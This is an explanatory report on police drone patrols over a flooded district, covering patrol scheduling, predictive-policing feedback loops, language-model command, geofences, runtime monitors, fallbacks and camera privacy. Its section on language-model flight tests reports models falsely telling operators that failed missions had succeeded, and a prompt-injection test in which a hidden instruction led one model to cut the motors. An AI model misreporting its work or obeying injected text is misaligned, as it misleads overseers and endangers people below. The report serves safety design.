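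Researchers therefore include charging in the problem. In *Persistent Surveillance With Energy-Constrained UAVs and Mobile Charging Stations* (2019), Seyedi, Yazıcıoğlu and Aksaray minimise the longest gap between visits for drones that recharge on ground vehicles. In *Bounds on Optimal Revisit Times in Persistent Monitoring Missions* (2021), Hari, Rathinam and colleagues study one drone whose charging station is away from the places it watches. The problem is NP-hard, so planners of large patrols usually settle for a good route instead of searching for the best one. In simulations, the revisit times of the routes that Hari and colleagues computed were on average within 0.01% of the best possible, provided the drone could fly far enough on one charge. Disputes about a patrol are therefore more likely to concern what police asked the software to optimise than how well it did so.

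### Patrols that an intruder can't predict

A burglar can learn a regular route. If he watches the drone from across the street for half an hour, he will know that he has nearly ten minutes before it comes back to A. Police can deal with this by choosing the order of visits at random, and they can use game theory to help decide how often to send the drone to each place.

Suppose a drone can cover only one of two targets at a time. An intruder values target A at 3 and target B at 1, and gains nothing if the drone catches him. He knows how often the drone covers each target but not where it is tonight. Let p be the probability that it covers A. If he goes to A, he succeeds only when the drone is at B, so his expected gain is 3 × (1 − p). If he goes to B, he succeeds only when the drone is at A, so his expected gain is 1 × p. The two expected gains are equal when 3 − 3p = p, which gives p =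 0.75.

At that point the intruder expects to gain 0.75 wherever he goes. Any other split of the drone's time lets him expect more. If the drone always covers A, he goes to B and gains 1. If it splits its time equally, he goes to A and expects to gain 1.5. So the drone should spend a quarter of its time at B, even though A is worth three times as much.

The result depends on guesses about the intruder. If he values A at only 2, p falls to 2/3. If the values are 3 and 1 but the thermal camera misses one person in five, p rises to 0.875. Police have to estimate these numbers, and a planner that presents 0.75 as the optimal answer obscures how much it depends on their estimates. The game also leaves out everyone except the intruder, including residents whose gardens lie under the route to A.

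Randomness makes the patrol harder to audit. A checker can compare the drone's path with the plan when the route is fixed, but a random plan allows nearly any path, so the checker has to examine how the software chose it. Suppose the drone made 40 choices and covered A 36 times, when the expected number at p = 0.75 is 30. Chance alone would produce 36 or more in about one in 60 such patrols, so the result is a reason to ask questions but doesn't prove that anyone interfered.

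A better check uses the seed, the number from which a computer generates its "random" choices. A checker who has the program, the seed and the probabilities can rerun the planner and compare the result with the flight, because the same inputs always produce the same sequence. But an officer who wanted the drone over a particular block of flats could try one seed after another until the software produced a suitable route, and the rerun would still match. To prevent this, police could lodge a cryptographic fingerprint of the seed with an outside body before the patrol and disclose the seed afterwards. They would also have to log every time the supervisor overrode the software, because those choices are not random.

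### When records steer the patrol

Police often set priorities from records of past incidents, but patrols also produce records. If the planner sends the drone to areas with many recorded incidents, and the drone finds more incidents there because it is patrolling those areas, the next plan will send it there even more.

In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Lum and Isaac tested this idea with drug crime in Oakland, California. They estimated where drug users lived by combining a national health survey with a synthetic population, which is a computer-generated population that matches the city's demographics. By this estimate, drug use was spread fairly evenly across Oakland, but police had recorded about 200 times as many drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas as in places outside them.

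Lum and Isaac then ran the records through an algorithm published by PredPol, a US company that sold crime-prediction software. The algorithm assumes that each crime raises the risk of others nearby for a while, much as an earthquake raises the risk of aftershocks. It would have sent police to Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at roughly the same rate. In a further simulation, Lum and Isaac assumed that police found 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and they added those extra crimes to its data. The algorithm then gave steadily higher odds that crime was concentrated in the places it had already picked.

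The Markup (2021), a news organisation that investigates technology, noted that the study used no actual predictions from PredPol. But The Markup's own analysis found that the software disproportionately targeted low-income, Black and Latino neighbourhoods. The study refers to arrests, but Lum later explained in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the human-rights statistics group HRDAG, that the data were a version of the Oakland police's crime reports.

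Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explained the loop mathematically. They imagine one officer, two areas and an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each area. Each day somebody draws a ball, sends the officer to the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of that colour goes in. With n balls for each area and a crime rate of λ, the next new ball belongs to area A with probability

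n_A λ_A / (n_A λ_A + n_B λ_B).

If the urn holds 90 balls for A and 10 for B, and crime is equally common in both, the next new ball is still nine times as likely to belong to A, so the mix of balls never comes to reflect the equal crime rates. The outcome is worse if the rates differ even slightly. With rates of 10% and 11%, the officer eventually goes to the 11% area every day.

With the Oakland data, a fair split between the two areas with the most recorded incidents would have sent 56.7% of patrols to the busier one, but the urn model sent all of them there. When Ensign and colleagues added incidents that residents had reported and gave them equal weight, the error shrank but did not disappear.

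Their remedy is to discard some of the incidents that patrols find. If police go to an area 90% of the time, the system should discard 90% of the incidents that officers discover there, and 10% if they go 10% of the time. In the simulations, this brought the urn back to the right split. But the correction works only if police know the probability with which they sent each patrol. The log of probabilities that an auditor needs for a random patrol would therefore also supply the figures for this correction. Ensign and colleagues also assume that residents report crime in proportion to how often it occurs, and they warn that the remedy may fail otherwise.

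Emergency calls are a doubtful guide to where crime occurs. According to *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025), people are more willing to report crime when they regard the police as just and legitimate. A patrol that follows emergency calls may therefore neglect places where people have stopped calling.

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) reports a randomised trial of a predictive policing algorithm in three divisions of the Los Angeles police. Each day officers received a map of twenty small target areas, randomly assigned to come from either the algorithm or a human analyst. The ethnic make-up of those arrested did not differ significantly between the two. The algorithm's target areas had about twice as many arrests, but also roughly twice as much crime. The evidence comes from real patrols,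 although Brantingham and Mohler had helped develop the algorithm. The algorithm used reported burglaries and car crime, not drug arrests, and the trial compared it with analysts who may have been biased themselves. The trial did not test what happens after years of feedback.

*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore. It found feedback loops in both predictive software and ordinary hot-spot policing, which sends officers to places with many recorded crimes. Predictive software was fairer and more accurate at first, but its bias grew faster. In some cases the bias led to over-policing of white neighbourhoods, the opposite of the Oakland result. So the loop doesn't always hurt the same people, and a city can't assume another city's findings apply to it.

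The choice of data and the rotation of patrols both seem to help. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020) describes a field trial in Pittsburgh that used selected crime reports and emergency calls but left out arrests and drug offences. Patrols of temporary hot spots spread police more widely than patrols of chronic ones, and no temporary hot spot received patrols more than 15% of the time over the year. The researchers were unsure whether the benefits would last in a larger programme.

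All of this work concerns officers on the ground, so any conclusion about drones is an inference. The feedback loop could be particularly bad in an evacuated district, where hardly anyone is left to report a burglary, so nearly all new records come from the drone. Ensign and colleagues found the strongest loop when patrols supplied all the data. The loop has little time to build up over three nights, but a border or waterfront patrol can run every day for years.

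One advantage of drones is that police can know exactly how long the camera watched each sector. Suppose a drone spends five hours of the night over A and finds six people, then spends an hour and 40 minutes over B and finds two. The raw counts make A look three times as busy, but the rate in both sectors is 1.2 people an hour. Planners should use the rate, with some allowance for trees and roofs that hide people from the camera. A prefect deciding whether to renew an order should be just as careful, because a raw count of detections would be as weak as the arrest figures in the Bas-Rhin case.

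### Giving orders in plain language

Language models could let a commander describe a patrol aloud instead of drawing it on a map. Researchers have tried this in several ways since 2025, and the results vary with how much of the job the model does.

In *Chat with UAV* (2025), one language-model agent plans the task from a spoken or typed request and another carries it out. On average, this division of work raised task success by 45.5% over a single-model design and improved recognition of what the user wanted by 24%.

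*LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation via Signal Temporal Logic Specification Translation* (2026) describes a more cautious system, which translates the order into a formal language for rules about time. One rule requires the drone to stay out of every no-fly area for the whole mission, which is stricter than a penalty and easier to check before take-off. In an outdoor test, a DJI Matrice 300 finished a search-and-rescue patrol in the time allowed, found the victim and alerted the operator. This single flight shows that the method can work, but more flights would be needed to estimate how often it does.

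*Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026) provides the best evidence on reliability. The paper tested language models that flew drones by calling functions such as "take off", and used flight records to score 1,037 trials, most of them in simulation. In the main tests, eight of eleven models passed at least 90% of their trials of six routine missions on one common autopilot, and seven did so on another.

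Those figures leave out timing. One mission required the drone to hover for about ten seconds, and only 26 of 110 trials came within two seconds of that. When hover time is scored, only one model reaches 90% on the first autopilot and three on the second. A language model has no clock, so ordinary code should handle a patrol's revisit times and its 06:00 finish.

The test most like a patrol was a long survey with sixteen waypoints, which a model had to start, supervise and finish. Three of nine attempts passed. Across all the trials, 124 flights failed, and in half of them the model reported success to the operator. One model reported its mission complete while the drone was 1,209 metres from its launch point. A supervisor who relied on the model's summary would have missed these failures. On real quadcopters, 25 of 27 scored trials passed, but the drones flew slowly inside netted cages.

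A plain script did better than the language models on tasks fixed in advance, passing all the routine missions and keeping exact time. The models were useful when an order left something open, such as an order to fly to the nearest hospital, which they carried out in 37 of 51 trials. Ramos Silva and Burke did not test ambiguous orders or changes of plan in flight, and a night patrol could easily involve both.

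Navigating by sight is harder still. In *AirNav* (2026), the best system completed 53 of 200 real-world tasks, half of them indoors. *Taking Flight with Dialogue* (Lim, Khor and colleagues, 2025) used small open models to steer a drone towards a named object. Three of the four language models always produced valid commands, but the best combination of models reached the object in only 8 of 20 simulated runs. Larger and newer models would probably do better, but checking that a command is valid still can't show that it is the right one.

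The sensible arrangement for the flooded district is close to the one Yuan and colleagues chose. A language model can turn the commander's sentence into a form, which the commander reads and signs before a conventional planner computes the route. If the commander says "keep an eye on the shops", the form must show how the model interpreted that, such as a visit to sector A every six minutes.

### Replanning or changing the strategy

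Some systems, such as the "agentic" drones that Sapkota and colleagues describe, keep planning after take-off. In *UAVGENT* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a language model checks at regular intervals whether a group of drones is still doing what the operator asked. If it isn't, the model moves the drones without a new order from the operator.

In this system's search mode, each drone looks for the target in its own part of a region. When one finds it, the model sends all of them there to form up around it. In a police patrol, the drones would then stop watching the rest of the district to surround one person, even though the software was working as designed.

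Before take-off, police write down the strategy: the places, the hours, what the drone looks for, what it records, the longest permitted gap for each sector and what happens after a detection. If the plan changes in flight and the new plan fits the written strategy, the change is replanning, and the software or the supervisor can make it. If somebody would have to edit the strategy to make the plan fit, the change is one of strategy, and the person who approved the strategy must approve the edit first.

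Here is how the test would work if the strategy allowed a maximum gap of 15 minutes.

| What happens | Result |
|---|---|
| A helicopter approaches and the drone waits for two minutes. No gap exceeds 15 minutes. | Replanning |
| Smoke covers sector D and the drone skips it for an hour. | Change of strategy, because the gap is too long |
| The software starts visiting A every six minutes and the others every 18. | Change of strategy |
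| The drone hovers over a person in the water until officers arrive. | Replanning if the strategy provides for it, otherwise a change |
| The route stays the same but the software starts reading number plates. | Change of strategy |
| The drone follows a resident home across the street. | Change of strategy, and the commander can't approve it because the order forbids it |

The strategy should specify in advance what the supervisor may do when someone is in danger, because there is no time to get a signature in a real emergency. Safety manoeuvres also have to take priority over the patrol. If smoke makes sector D unsafe for the drone, it should leave at once and the supervisor should report the gap in coverage to the commander.

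Software could apply much of this test. The form that Yuan and colleagues use already keeps earlier values unless the pilot changes them, so a separate program could lock the fields that belong to the strategy and reject any plan that alters them. A readable reason for each action would help with the rest. *Complex Autonomous UAV Task Execution and Decision-Making With s(CASP)* (Kimbrell, Tudor and colleagues, 2026) presents a planner that uses logical rules instead of a language model and can justify every action step by step. In a simulated city, the planner searched for vehicles in a no-driving zone. Its justifications can still be wrong if the facts behind them are wrong, for example if a thermal camera mistakes a dog for a child.

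The test fails if the strategy is vague. Nearly any flight fits an instruction to "watch the district", so police could call every change replanning. The test can also miss gradual drift. If the software compares each night's plan only with the previous night's, it could add a few minutes to sector A every night without any single change being large enough to notice. The software should therefore compare each new plan with the strategy that the commander signed.

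## How limits are enforced on the aircraft and its camera

Even if a planned route fits the signed strategy, wind, a fault or a mistyped coordinate can send the drone across the street to the occupied homes. Police therefore need limits that still work when this happens, and a patrol of the flooded district would normally have four.

| Safeguard | What it reads | When it acts | What it cannot detect |
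|---|---|---|---|
| Check before take-off | The route, the stored boundary and the launch point | Before the motors start | Later wind and faults, or a boundary that somebody drew in the wrong place |
| Geofence | The drone's estimated position and height | When the drone reaches or crosses the boundary | An error in the position estimate |
| Runtime monitor | Position, speed, time and the planner's commands | Throughout the flight, ideally before a breach | A breach of a rule that nobody wrote down |
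| Fallback | The kind of failure and the preset response | After a fault or another safeguard triggers it | Whether the response is safe in that particular place |

These safeguards mostly control the aircraft. The camera needs limits of its own.

### Before take-off

The ground software sends the boundary to the drone along with the route. According to *Geofence*, a manual page for PX4, one of the two main open-source autopilots, the flight controller rejects any boundary that doesn't contain the drone's home position. If the drone is in the air, the controller also rejects any boundary that the drone would breach immediately.

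If the dock for the flooded district stands on a police station two streets outside the cordon, a boundary that follows the cordon leaves out the home position and the upload fails. An officer in a hurry might then draw a bigger boundary that takes in the occupied homes. It would be better to put the dock on a dry roof inside the district. Otherwise the prefect has to authorise a narrow corridor to the dock, because the draft order keeps the drone inside the cordon.

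### At the boundary

A geofence is a software boundary that the aircraft must stay inside or outside. On a PX4 drone, the cordon would be a polygon to stay inside and the helipad a circle to stay outside. According to PX4, geofences also apply in manual flight, so they still limit where a supervisor who takes over the controls can fly.

The drone's response at the boundary depends on its settings. PX4 can respond to a breach with just a warning, although an immediate return is more common. PX4's *Safety Configuration (Failsafes)*, written for an older release, lists a setting for how many consecutive position readings must fall outside the geofence before it reacts. It also lists an experimental option that reacts to a predicted breach. On the other main open-source autopilot, ArduPilot, the user has to switch the geofence on and choose both the response and the distance to keep from the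 edge. *Geofence Failsafe Trigger*, from the drone maker DeltaQuad's manual, lists the radius and height limits as off by default.

A drone could satisfy a contract that requires "a geofence" even if it only shows the supervisor a message when it crosses the boundary. Police drones often run their maker's own software, and geofence settings may differ between makers, so a force should ask for a list of the settings and attach it to the order.

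Settings can't keep a drone within its limits if damage prevents it from steering. A manual from the drone maker Sentera describes an aircraft with a broken linkage that flies in circles as it drifts downwind. It may cross the geofence and trigger the automatic return, but it probably can't fly home with a damaged control surface.

### How much room the drone needs to stop

A geofence that reacts at the cordon reacts too late. Before it starts to brake, a drone flying at speed v covers v × t, where t is the reaction delay. If it then slows at a steady rate a, it needs v/a seconds to stop, at an average speed of v/2, so it covers another v²/(2a). It may also be closer to the edge than it calculates, by a position error e. The safety margin is therefore

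m = vt + v²/(2a) + e.

A drone flying at 12 m/s, with a delay of 1 s, braking of 4 m/s² and an error of 5 m, needs a margin of 12 + 18 + 5 = 35 m. The flooded district is 400 m wide, so a 35 m margin on each side leaves a usable strip 330 m wide. With the same margin at both ends, the drone can use about 73% of the district.

Dronedesk's *Drone flight geography calculator*, which is based on a guide from the German aviation authority, uses a formula of the same form. It adds up several position errors and calculates the braking rate from the angle at which the drone tilts to stop. A rate of 4 m/s² corresponds to a tilt of about 22 degrees.

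A tailwind that raises the drone's ground speed from 12 to 17 m/s increases the margin to 58 m, mainly because braking distance increases with the square of the speed. The wind may also weaken the braking. If buildings block some satellites and the position error rises to 15 m, the margin reaches 68 m and the strip shrinks to 264 m. The drone also travels farther if it waits for several readings outside the boundary before reacting. A drone that updates its position five times a second and waits for five readings takes about a second to react.

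Slower flight is the easiest remedy. At 6 m/s in the original conditions, the margin is only 15.5 m, so police could patrol more of the district by setting a lower speed limit near the edges.

These margins assume that the motors keep working. Ignoring air resistance, a drone that falls from 60 m while moving at 12 m/s takes 3.5 seconds to reach the ground and travels 42 m sideways in that time. If the motors fail just as the drone should begin to brake, it can come down 12 + 42 + 5 = 59 m beyond the point where the geofence reacted. With a 35 m margin, that is 24 m outside the cordon, where people live.

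German practice adds a further strip for this, called the ground risk buffer. It lies outside the space reserved for emergency manoeuvres, which dipul, the federal drone platform, describes as halting, turning back or releasing a parachute. The BBK, Germany's civil protection office, advises emergency services to start with the buffer's outer edge, placing it at the line between emergency workers and the public, such as a cordon. The drone then flies in the space that is left.

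### A monitor outside the planner

A runtime monitor is a separate program that checks the drone's behaviour during flight and can hand control to a simpler, safe routine. Nobody can prove that a language model will always plan correctly, but engineers can keep a monitor short enough to test thoroughly. They can also run it on separate hardware, as in the uncrewed aircraft described in *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off* (2020), so that it can keep running if the planning software crashes.

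Speed is another reason to keep the fixed checks separate from the language model. Ramos Silva and Burke found that the language models in their flight tests typically took between 0.6 and 3.1 seconds per turn, with no upper limit on how long a turn could take. At 12 m/s, a drone covers 37 m in 3.1 seconds, which is more than the 35 m margin. The fixed checks on their server added a median of 0.12 milliseconds to each command.

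Those checks mostly reject bad commands, which doesn't help when the wind is already pushing the drone towards the boundary. Commands sent from another ground station also bypass the server. A stronger monitor would run on the aircraft and be able to take control.

*The Assurance Monitor Pattern* (Duracz, Chandy and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulation of a monitor designed to act before a breach. To save energy, the drone found its position by matching photographs of the ground with stored aerial images, and it used GPS only when necessary. At each step the monitor estimated the risk of entering a no-fly area, with a limit of 5%. When wind raised the estimate from 2.0% to 30.9%, the monitor triggered a GPS reading, which lowered the estimate to 1.9%, and the drone continued on its course. One step later the estimate was high again, and a GPS reading confirmed the risk at 34.1%, so the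 monitor changed the drone's course.

Duracz and colleagues warn that such predictions can produce false alarms and unnecessary manoeuvres. Police would have to choose the limit carefully. If it is too low, the drone will repeatedly turn away from a boundary it was not going to cross, and its supervisor may start to ignore the alerts.

A monitor can also take over gradually. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports a flight test on an F-16 fighter in which a safety filter took a growing share of control as the aircraft approached a geofence. The filter turned the jet until it flew parallel to the boundary. The pilot then tried to roll towards the boundary for about 25 seconds, but the aircraft stayed inside. The test shows that a filter can override a human pilot, although a fast jet handles very differently from a small drone in gusts between buildings.

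A monitor that uses the same satellite receiver as the planner will have the same position errors. Accidental or deliberate interference with positioning signals can make both programs calculate that the drone is inside the district when it is outside. A second source of position, such as the camera matching in the simulation, can reveal that the satellite position may be wrong. Somebody still has to decide in advance what the drone should do when the two sources disagree.

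### Writing the rule

A monitor needs its rules in a form that leaves nothing to interpretation. Engineers often use signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about measurements over time. For the flooded district, "always stay inside, and leave by 06:00" could become

G[0,600] (d > 0) ∧ G[600,660] (h < 1).

Time is counted in minutes from 20:00, so 600 means 06:00. G means "always during this period" and ∧ means "and". The distance d is measured in metres from the drone to the nearest edge of the district, and is negative when the drone is outside the district. The drone's height above its dock is h. Because the dock is inside the district, "leave" means that the drone comes down by 06:00 and stays down for the next hour.

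Such a formula is easy to get wrong. If the second half required only that the drone be on its dock at some moment before 06:00, the first battery change would satisfy it, and the drone could then fly until noon. Kimbrell and colleagues illustrate their logic-based planner with a rule that a place is unsafe if it is on fire *and* a no-fly zone. Taken literally, that rule would treat the hospital helipad, a no-fly zone, as unsafe only if it was also on fire. The rule is just a teaching example, but it shows why police should test each rule on flights that ought to fail it.

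A monitor can measure how close the drone came to breaking a rule. *RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025) describes a tool that does this for rules written in signal temporal logic. In one example, a signal must stay at or below 1.1. A signal that peaks just under the limit scores +0.048, and one that exceeds it scores −0.198. A rule that must "always" hold receives its lowest score over the period, and two rules joined by "and" receive the lower of their two scores.

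Suppose the patrol drone never comes closer than 12 m to the edge but is still 60 m above its dock at 06:00. The first half of the formula scores +12 and the second scores 1 − 60 = −59, so the flight scores −59.

The score also helps show whether a drone kept to a rule when its recorded positions are inexact. *Learning-'N-Flying* (2021) explains that if a path satisfies a rule with a score of r, every path within r of it at each moment also satisfies the rule. A drone that scores +12 on the boundary rule stayed inside the boundary even if each recorded position is off by 5 m. With the same error, a drone that scores +3 may have gone outside.

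But the score is a poor measure of how serious a breach was. A drone that hovers 3 m above its dock for an hour after the deadline scores −2, while one that is ten seconds late descending from 60 m scores −59. A supervisor or a court would probably consider the hour-long hover more serious.

A live monitor can't determine at 05:50 whether the drone will land by 06:00. Yamaguchi and colleagues handle rules about the future by waiting until the relevant period is over, or by using rules that refer only to the past. Both methods can record a breach, but too late to prevent it. To get the drone down on time, police need another rule, such as requiring it to head back when the time left falls below the flight time home plus a reserve.

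A drone can also comply with a rule only because the rule was never triggered. For example, if the drone must blur any home within one second of recognising it, but its software never recognises a home, the drone complies without blurring anything. Yamaguchi and colleagues include an extension that separates a system's inputs from its outputs, which lets a checker detect such cases.

### Tests with language models

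Early tests measured whether language models would refuse dangerous orders. *Defining and Evaluating Physical Safety for Large Language Models* (Tang, Chen and Ho, 2024) tested models on more than 400 drone instructions, including some to fly in no-drone zones. Llama-2-7B-Chat scored highest for complying with regulations, at 90.62%. Models that were better at writing drone code tended to be less safe. Adding safety examples to the prompt raised GPT-3.5-turbo's score for recognising and avoiding dangerous situations from 12.5% to 87.2%. These models are long out of date, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

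In newer tests, Ramos Silva and Burke assumed that the model would sometimes fail, so they placed the limits outside the model. In 110 simulated trials, they ordered eleven models to fly to a point 50 km away, beyond the geofence. The models declined in 48 trials. In the other 62 they issued the command, and the server blocked it every time. When they gave models the same mission through a different server without a geofence, the drone left its permitted zone in 9 of 30 trials.

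Another test hid an instruction to cut the motors in the text the models read. Before carrying out any dangerous command, the server required the model to confirm it by sending back a one-time code. With its reasoning switched off, one model returned the code and cut the motors in all ten trials, though the simulated drone was on the ground each time. It refused every time when its reasoning was switched on. Ramos Silva and Burke recommend sending the confirmation through a channel the model can't read from or write to, such as a button the operator presses.

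The results strongly support putting limits where the model can't change them, but they don't show that this particular geofence would hold over a city. The geofence covers only two dimensions, with a separate limit on height, and the researchers designed all the tests themselves. They also found and fixed faults in their own safeguards, including a height check that could have hidden a geofence breach.

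*Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms* (Cleland-Huang, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025) is about drones that change their own plans while searching for a missing person. The software assigns a probability to each search strategy. If one strategy is clearly the most probable, say at 65%, a drone can adapt within it but needs human approval to switch to another. Other guardrails check whether a detour is worthwhile and whether there are legal or ethical objections. The language model cannot override the safety limits, which are geofences, height limits, a maximum range and a battery reserve.

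The researchers tried this in simulations with seven profiles of missing people, 20 clues and three locations. In one search, a drone spotted a lost girl's red hat at a lake, and an operator approved switching the search to the water. Each language-model stage took 30 to 45 seconds, which is fast enough for choosing where to search but too slow for stopping at a boundary. The study does not report how often the guardrails blocked a bad plan or let one through, so it is better evidence of how to design such a system than of how well one works.

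### When the fallback breaks a rule

Once a safeguard detects a problem, the drone usually hovers, returns to its dock or lands. Hovering drains the battery and needs a reliable position estimate. Returning takes the drone over whatever lies between it and the dock. Landing in a flooded street will probably destroy the drone, and someone may be underneath. ArduPilot's *Advanced Failsafe Configuration* describes a harsher option, in which the autopilot ends the flight immediately after a breach and the aircraft can't recover.

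If simultaneous failures call for both a return and a landing, PX4 lands the drone because landing is the more severe action. It uses the same ranking whether the drone is above a dry car park or two metres of water.

Safeguards can conflict even when each works as designed. Suppose the drone loses its radio link on the far side of the hospital and is preset to fly straight back to the dock. That route crosses the helipad, where a rescue helicopter may be landing. If the geofence around the helipad stops the drone at the edge, it may hover there until the battery runs low and then come down in the water.

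Flying around a circular no-fly area with a 50 m radius, instead of straight across it, adds only 57 m, or about five seconds at 12 m/s, but somebody has to plan the detour before the link fails.

*Multi-Agent gatekeeper* (2025) describes software that pairs each planned path with a backup path and a time for switching to it. The backup must end somewhere a simple controller can keep the aircraft safe from then on. For a battery-powered drone over a flood, that means a place to land, so police could choose a dry, flat roof on each side of the hospital. The planner would then reject any part of the patrol from which the drone couldn't reach one of those roofs or its dock without crossing the helipad.

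Some conflicts will remain, for example when a failing battery leaves too little charge for the detour. Cleland-Huang and colleagues refer disputes about protected airspace to the human operator. That is sensible when there is time and a working link, but a lost link is one of the main reasons for a fallback, so people have to rank the rules before the first flight.

The aviation authority is responsible for the safety of the helicopters, so it should decide, after consulting the hospital, whether a fallback may ever enter a no-fly area. The police commander can rank the remaining rules within that decision, and the prefect can attach the ranking to the order. People in the air and on the ground should come first, then the cordon and the privacy of the homes opposite, then the patrol, and finally the drone, even though the commander may have to pay for a new one. Under this ranking, a drone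 that can't get round the helipad lands in the water, provided nobody is below.

### What the camera can see from inside

Suppose the drone hovers 60 m above the middle of the district with its camera pointing 10 degrees below the horizon. The camera is centred on ground 60 / tan 10° = 340 m away. The nearest edge of the district is 200 m away, so the drone can film a street 140 m outside the district without approaching the geofence.

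If the camera's vertical field of view is 20 degrees, the picture starts 165 m from the drone and extends to the horizon at the top.

Police could limit how far the camera tilts up, but a single fixed angle wouldn't be enough. From the middle of the district, this camera would have to point at least 27 degrees below horizontal to keep the whole picture within the nearest edge. From 35 m inside the cordon, facing outwards, it would have to point about 70 degrees down. The software would have to recalculate the limit from the drone's position, height and heading as it flew, and allow for errors in all three. A supervisor would also lose the long view that makes a drone useful, so police may resist such a limit unless the order requires it.

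A camera tilt limit that officers can't switch off would be the kind of technical barrier that the Paris police drones lacked in 2020, but it wouldn't stop officers from zooming in on a doorway inside the cordon.

### Masking and blurring

Software can also mask the homes opposite by blacking them out in the picture. It must calculate where each home appears on the screen, which is difficult at shallow camera angles. From 60 m up, with the camera pointing 10 degrees below the horizon, a one-degree error in that angle shifts the centre of the picture by more than 30 m on the ground. At 45 degrees the shift is about 2 m. Masking is therefore much less reliable at shallow angles, where the mask needs to cover a good deal more than the house.

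Automatic blurring relies on software recognising what to hide, instead of on location. It can hide a face or a number plate anywhere in the picture, but anything the software misses stays clear. Blurring the whole picture avoids this problem but removes detail that the police may need.

*Privaros* (Beck, Vijeev and Ganapathy, 2020) measured the overhead of on-board privacy controls designed for delivery drones that fly over other people's property. The owner of a campus, for example, could require drones to process video only on board, to blur it before transmission or to stay in set lanes. The drone stores these policies and loads each one when its GPS shows it has entered the area. The operating system then controls which programs may receive the camera's video. If the policy requires on-board processing, the navigation software can use the video, but no program can save or transmit it.

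In a bench test, sending pictures through a program that lightly blurred every frame increased the delay from 8.1 to 21.5 milliseconds. About 70% of the extra delay came from rerouting the pictures and the rest from the blurring. The computer board used 8.1% more power, which was less than half a watt and far less than the motors draw. Software that has to find faces or houses first would add more delay and use more power. Even so, these figures make it hard to argue that basic blurring on board is too slow or uses too much battery.

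Beck and colleagues also wrote a malicious program that posed as a camera-status tool and tried to send out pictures. Their system blocked the program, even when it tried to bypass the drone's normal messaging software. However, the system can't stop someone from attaching a second camera to the drone, and a wrong GPS position could cause it to load the wrong policy.

The police would control both the drone and its privacy policy, so somebody outside the force, such as the data protection authority, would have to approve the policy and any change to it. The police would also need to show that the drone was running the approved software during a given patrol.

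Where the blurring happens matters legally, because the Paris police lost in court in December 2020 over images they blurred too late. Blurring on the drone would keep clear images out of the command centre, but the camera would still capture them, and a court might object to that too.

Under the strictest arrangement for the flooded district, the drone would process all video on board and send only an alert and a location when its thermal camera detects a person. Nobody at the command centre would see into the homes opposite. But this depends on automatic detection, whose legal basis in France is unclear, so police may have to send live video to a supervisor instead.

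## Who supervises the flight and what they can catch

If police send live video from the flooded district to a supervising officer, the officer has to catch what the drone's onboard safeguards miss. A geofence, for example, can't distinguish a burglar from a resident fetching her medicine. How much the officer catches depends on their training, how many drones they are watching and how long they have been at the screen. Aviation law covers some of these factors, but mainly to prevent collisions and crashes.

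### The remote pilot in command

American police can fly drones under either Part 107, the federal rules for small civil drones, or Part 91, the federal government's general flight rules for aircraft. A force that flies as a "public aircraft operator" comes under Part 91 and can self-certify instead of certifying its pilots under Part 107, according to the FAA's *Drones in Public Safety* (2019).

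*Part 107* (eCFR, 2016), the government's online edition of the drone rules, makes one person, the remote pilot in command, directly responsible for each flight and the final authority over it. The pilot must hold a remote pilot certificate, which normally means passing a test of aeronautical knowledge. Before take-off, the pilot must check the drone and make sure it will not pose an undue danger to anyone if control fails. During the flight, the pilot must be able to direct the drone so that it obeys the rules. Someone without a certificate may handle the controls only if the pilot can take over immediately. In an emergency, the pilot may break any rule in Part 107 as far as the emergency requires.

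The pilot must ensure that the flight complies with "all applicable regulations of this chapter", which means the FAA's regulations, not state warrant laws or the force's policy. Police therefore have to make checking those other limits part of the supervisor's job.

Part 107 also forbids one person to fly two drones at once. The fast-track waiver that many forces now hold for flights beyond visual line of sight comes under Part 91. It lasts 48 months, allows night flights and doesn't require observers on the ground, according to the FAA's *Part 91 Public Aircraft/Public Safety Operations Certificate of Waiver and Authorization (CoW/A)* (2025). The waiver is still written for one pilot per drone, so a force that wants one pilot to fly several has to make a separate case to the FAA.

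### What Part 108 would change

In August 2025 the FAA proposed a general rule for flight beyond visual line of sight, known as Part 108. It would make the operating organisation responsible for safety and replace the remote pilot with two new roles. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* describes an operations supervisor, responsible for the safety and security of the whole operation, and a flight coordinator, who watches the aircraft and intervenes if necessary. Neither would need a pilot certificate, but the Transportation Security Administration would vet both. The FAA reasons that as drones become more autonomous, "the role of the pilot has and will continue to decrease" (quoted in DroneXL, 2025).

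A flight coordinator would need five hours' experience on the particular model, and five more every twelve months to stay current, according to Pilot Institute, a training company. The coordinator would have fewer controls than a pilot because, under the rule, the aircraft is expected to keep itself stable and deal with most faults.

There is a good argument for moving responsibility to the organisation, because a pilot on a night shift doesn't choose the software, maintain the dock or decide how long the shift lasts. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, says the change better matches how companies manage their drones, but questions whether the FAA has enough inspectors and enforcement power to oversee all the new operators. A police force may also lose a safeguard, because a remote pilot in command has personal legal authority to end a flight. Under the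 proposal, final authority would pass to the operations supervisor, who may not be watching, and a junior coordinator may hesitate to stop a patrol that a commander has ordered.

The proposal is vague about how many drones one coordinator may oversee. Pilot Institute reports that the manufacturer's manual would have to state a ratio of drones to coordinators, and that the FAA would assess each plan to fly several drones individually. Manufacturers have an interest in a high ratio because it makes the product cheaper to run. Autonomy Global's *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM* criticises the draft as inconsistent because it would let one supervisor oversee a whole fleet in some settings and only one drone in others.

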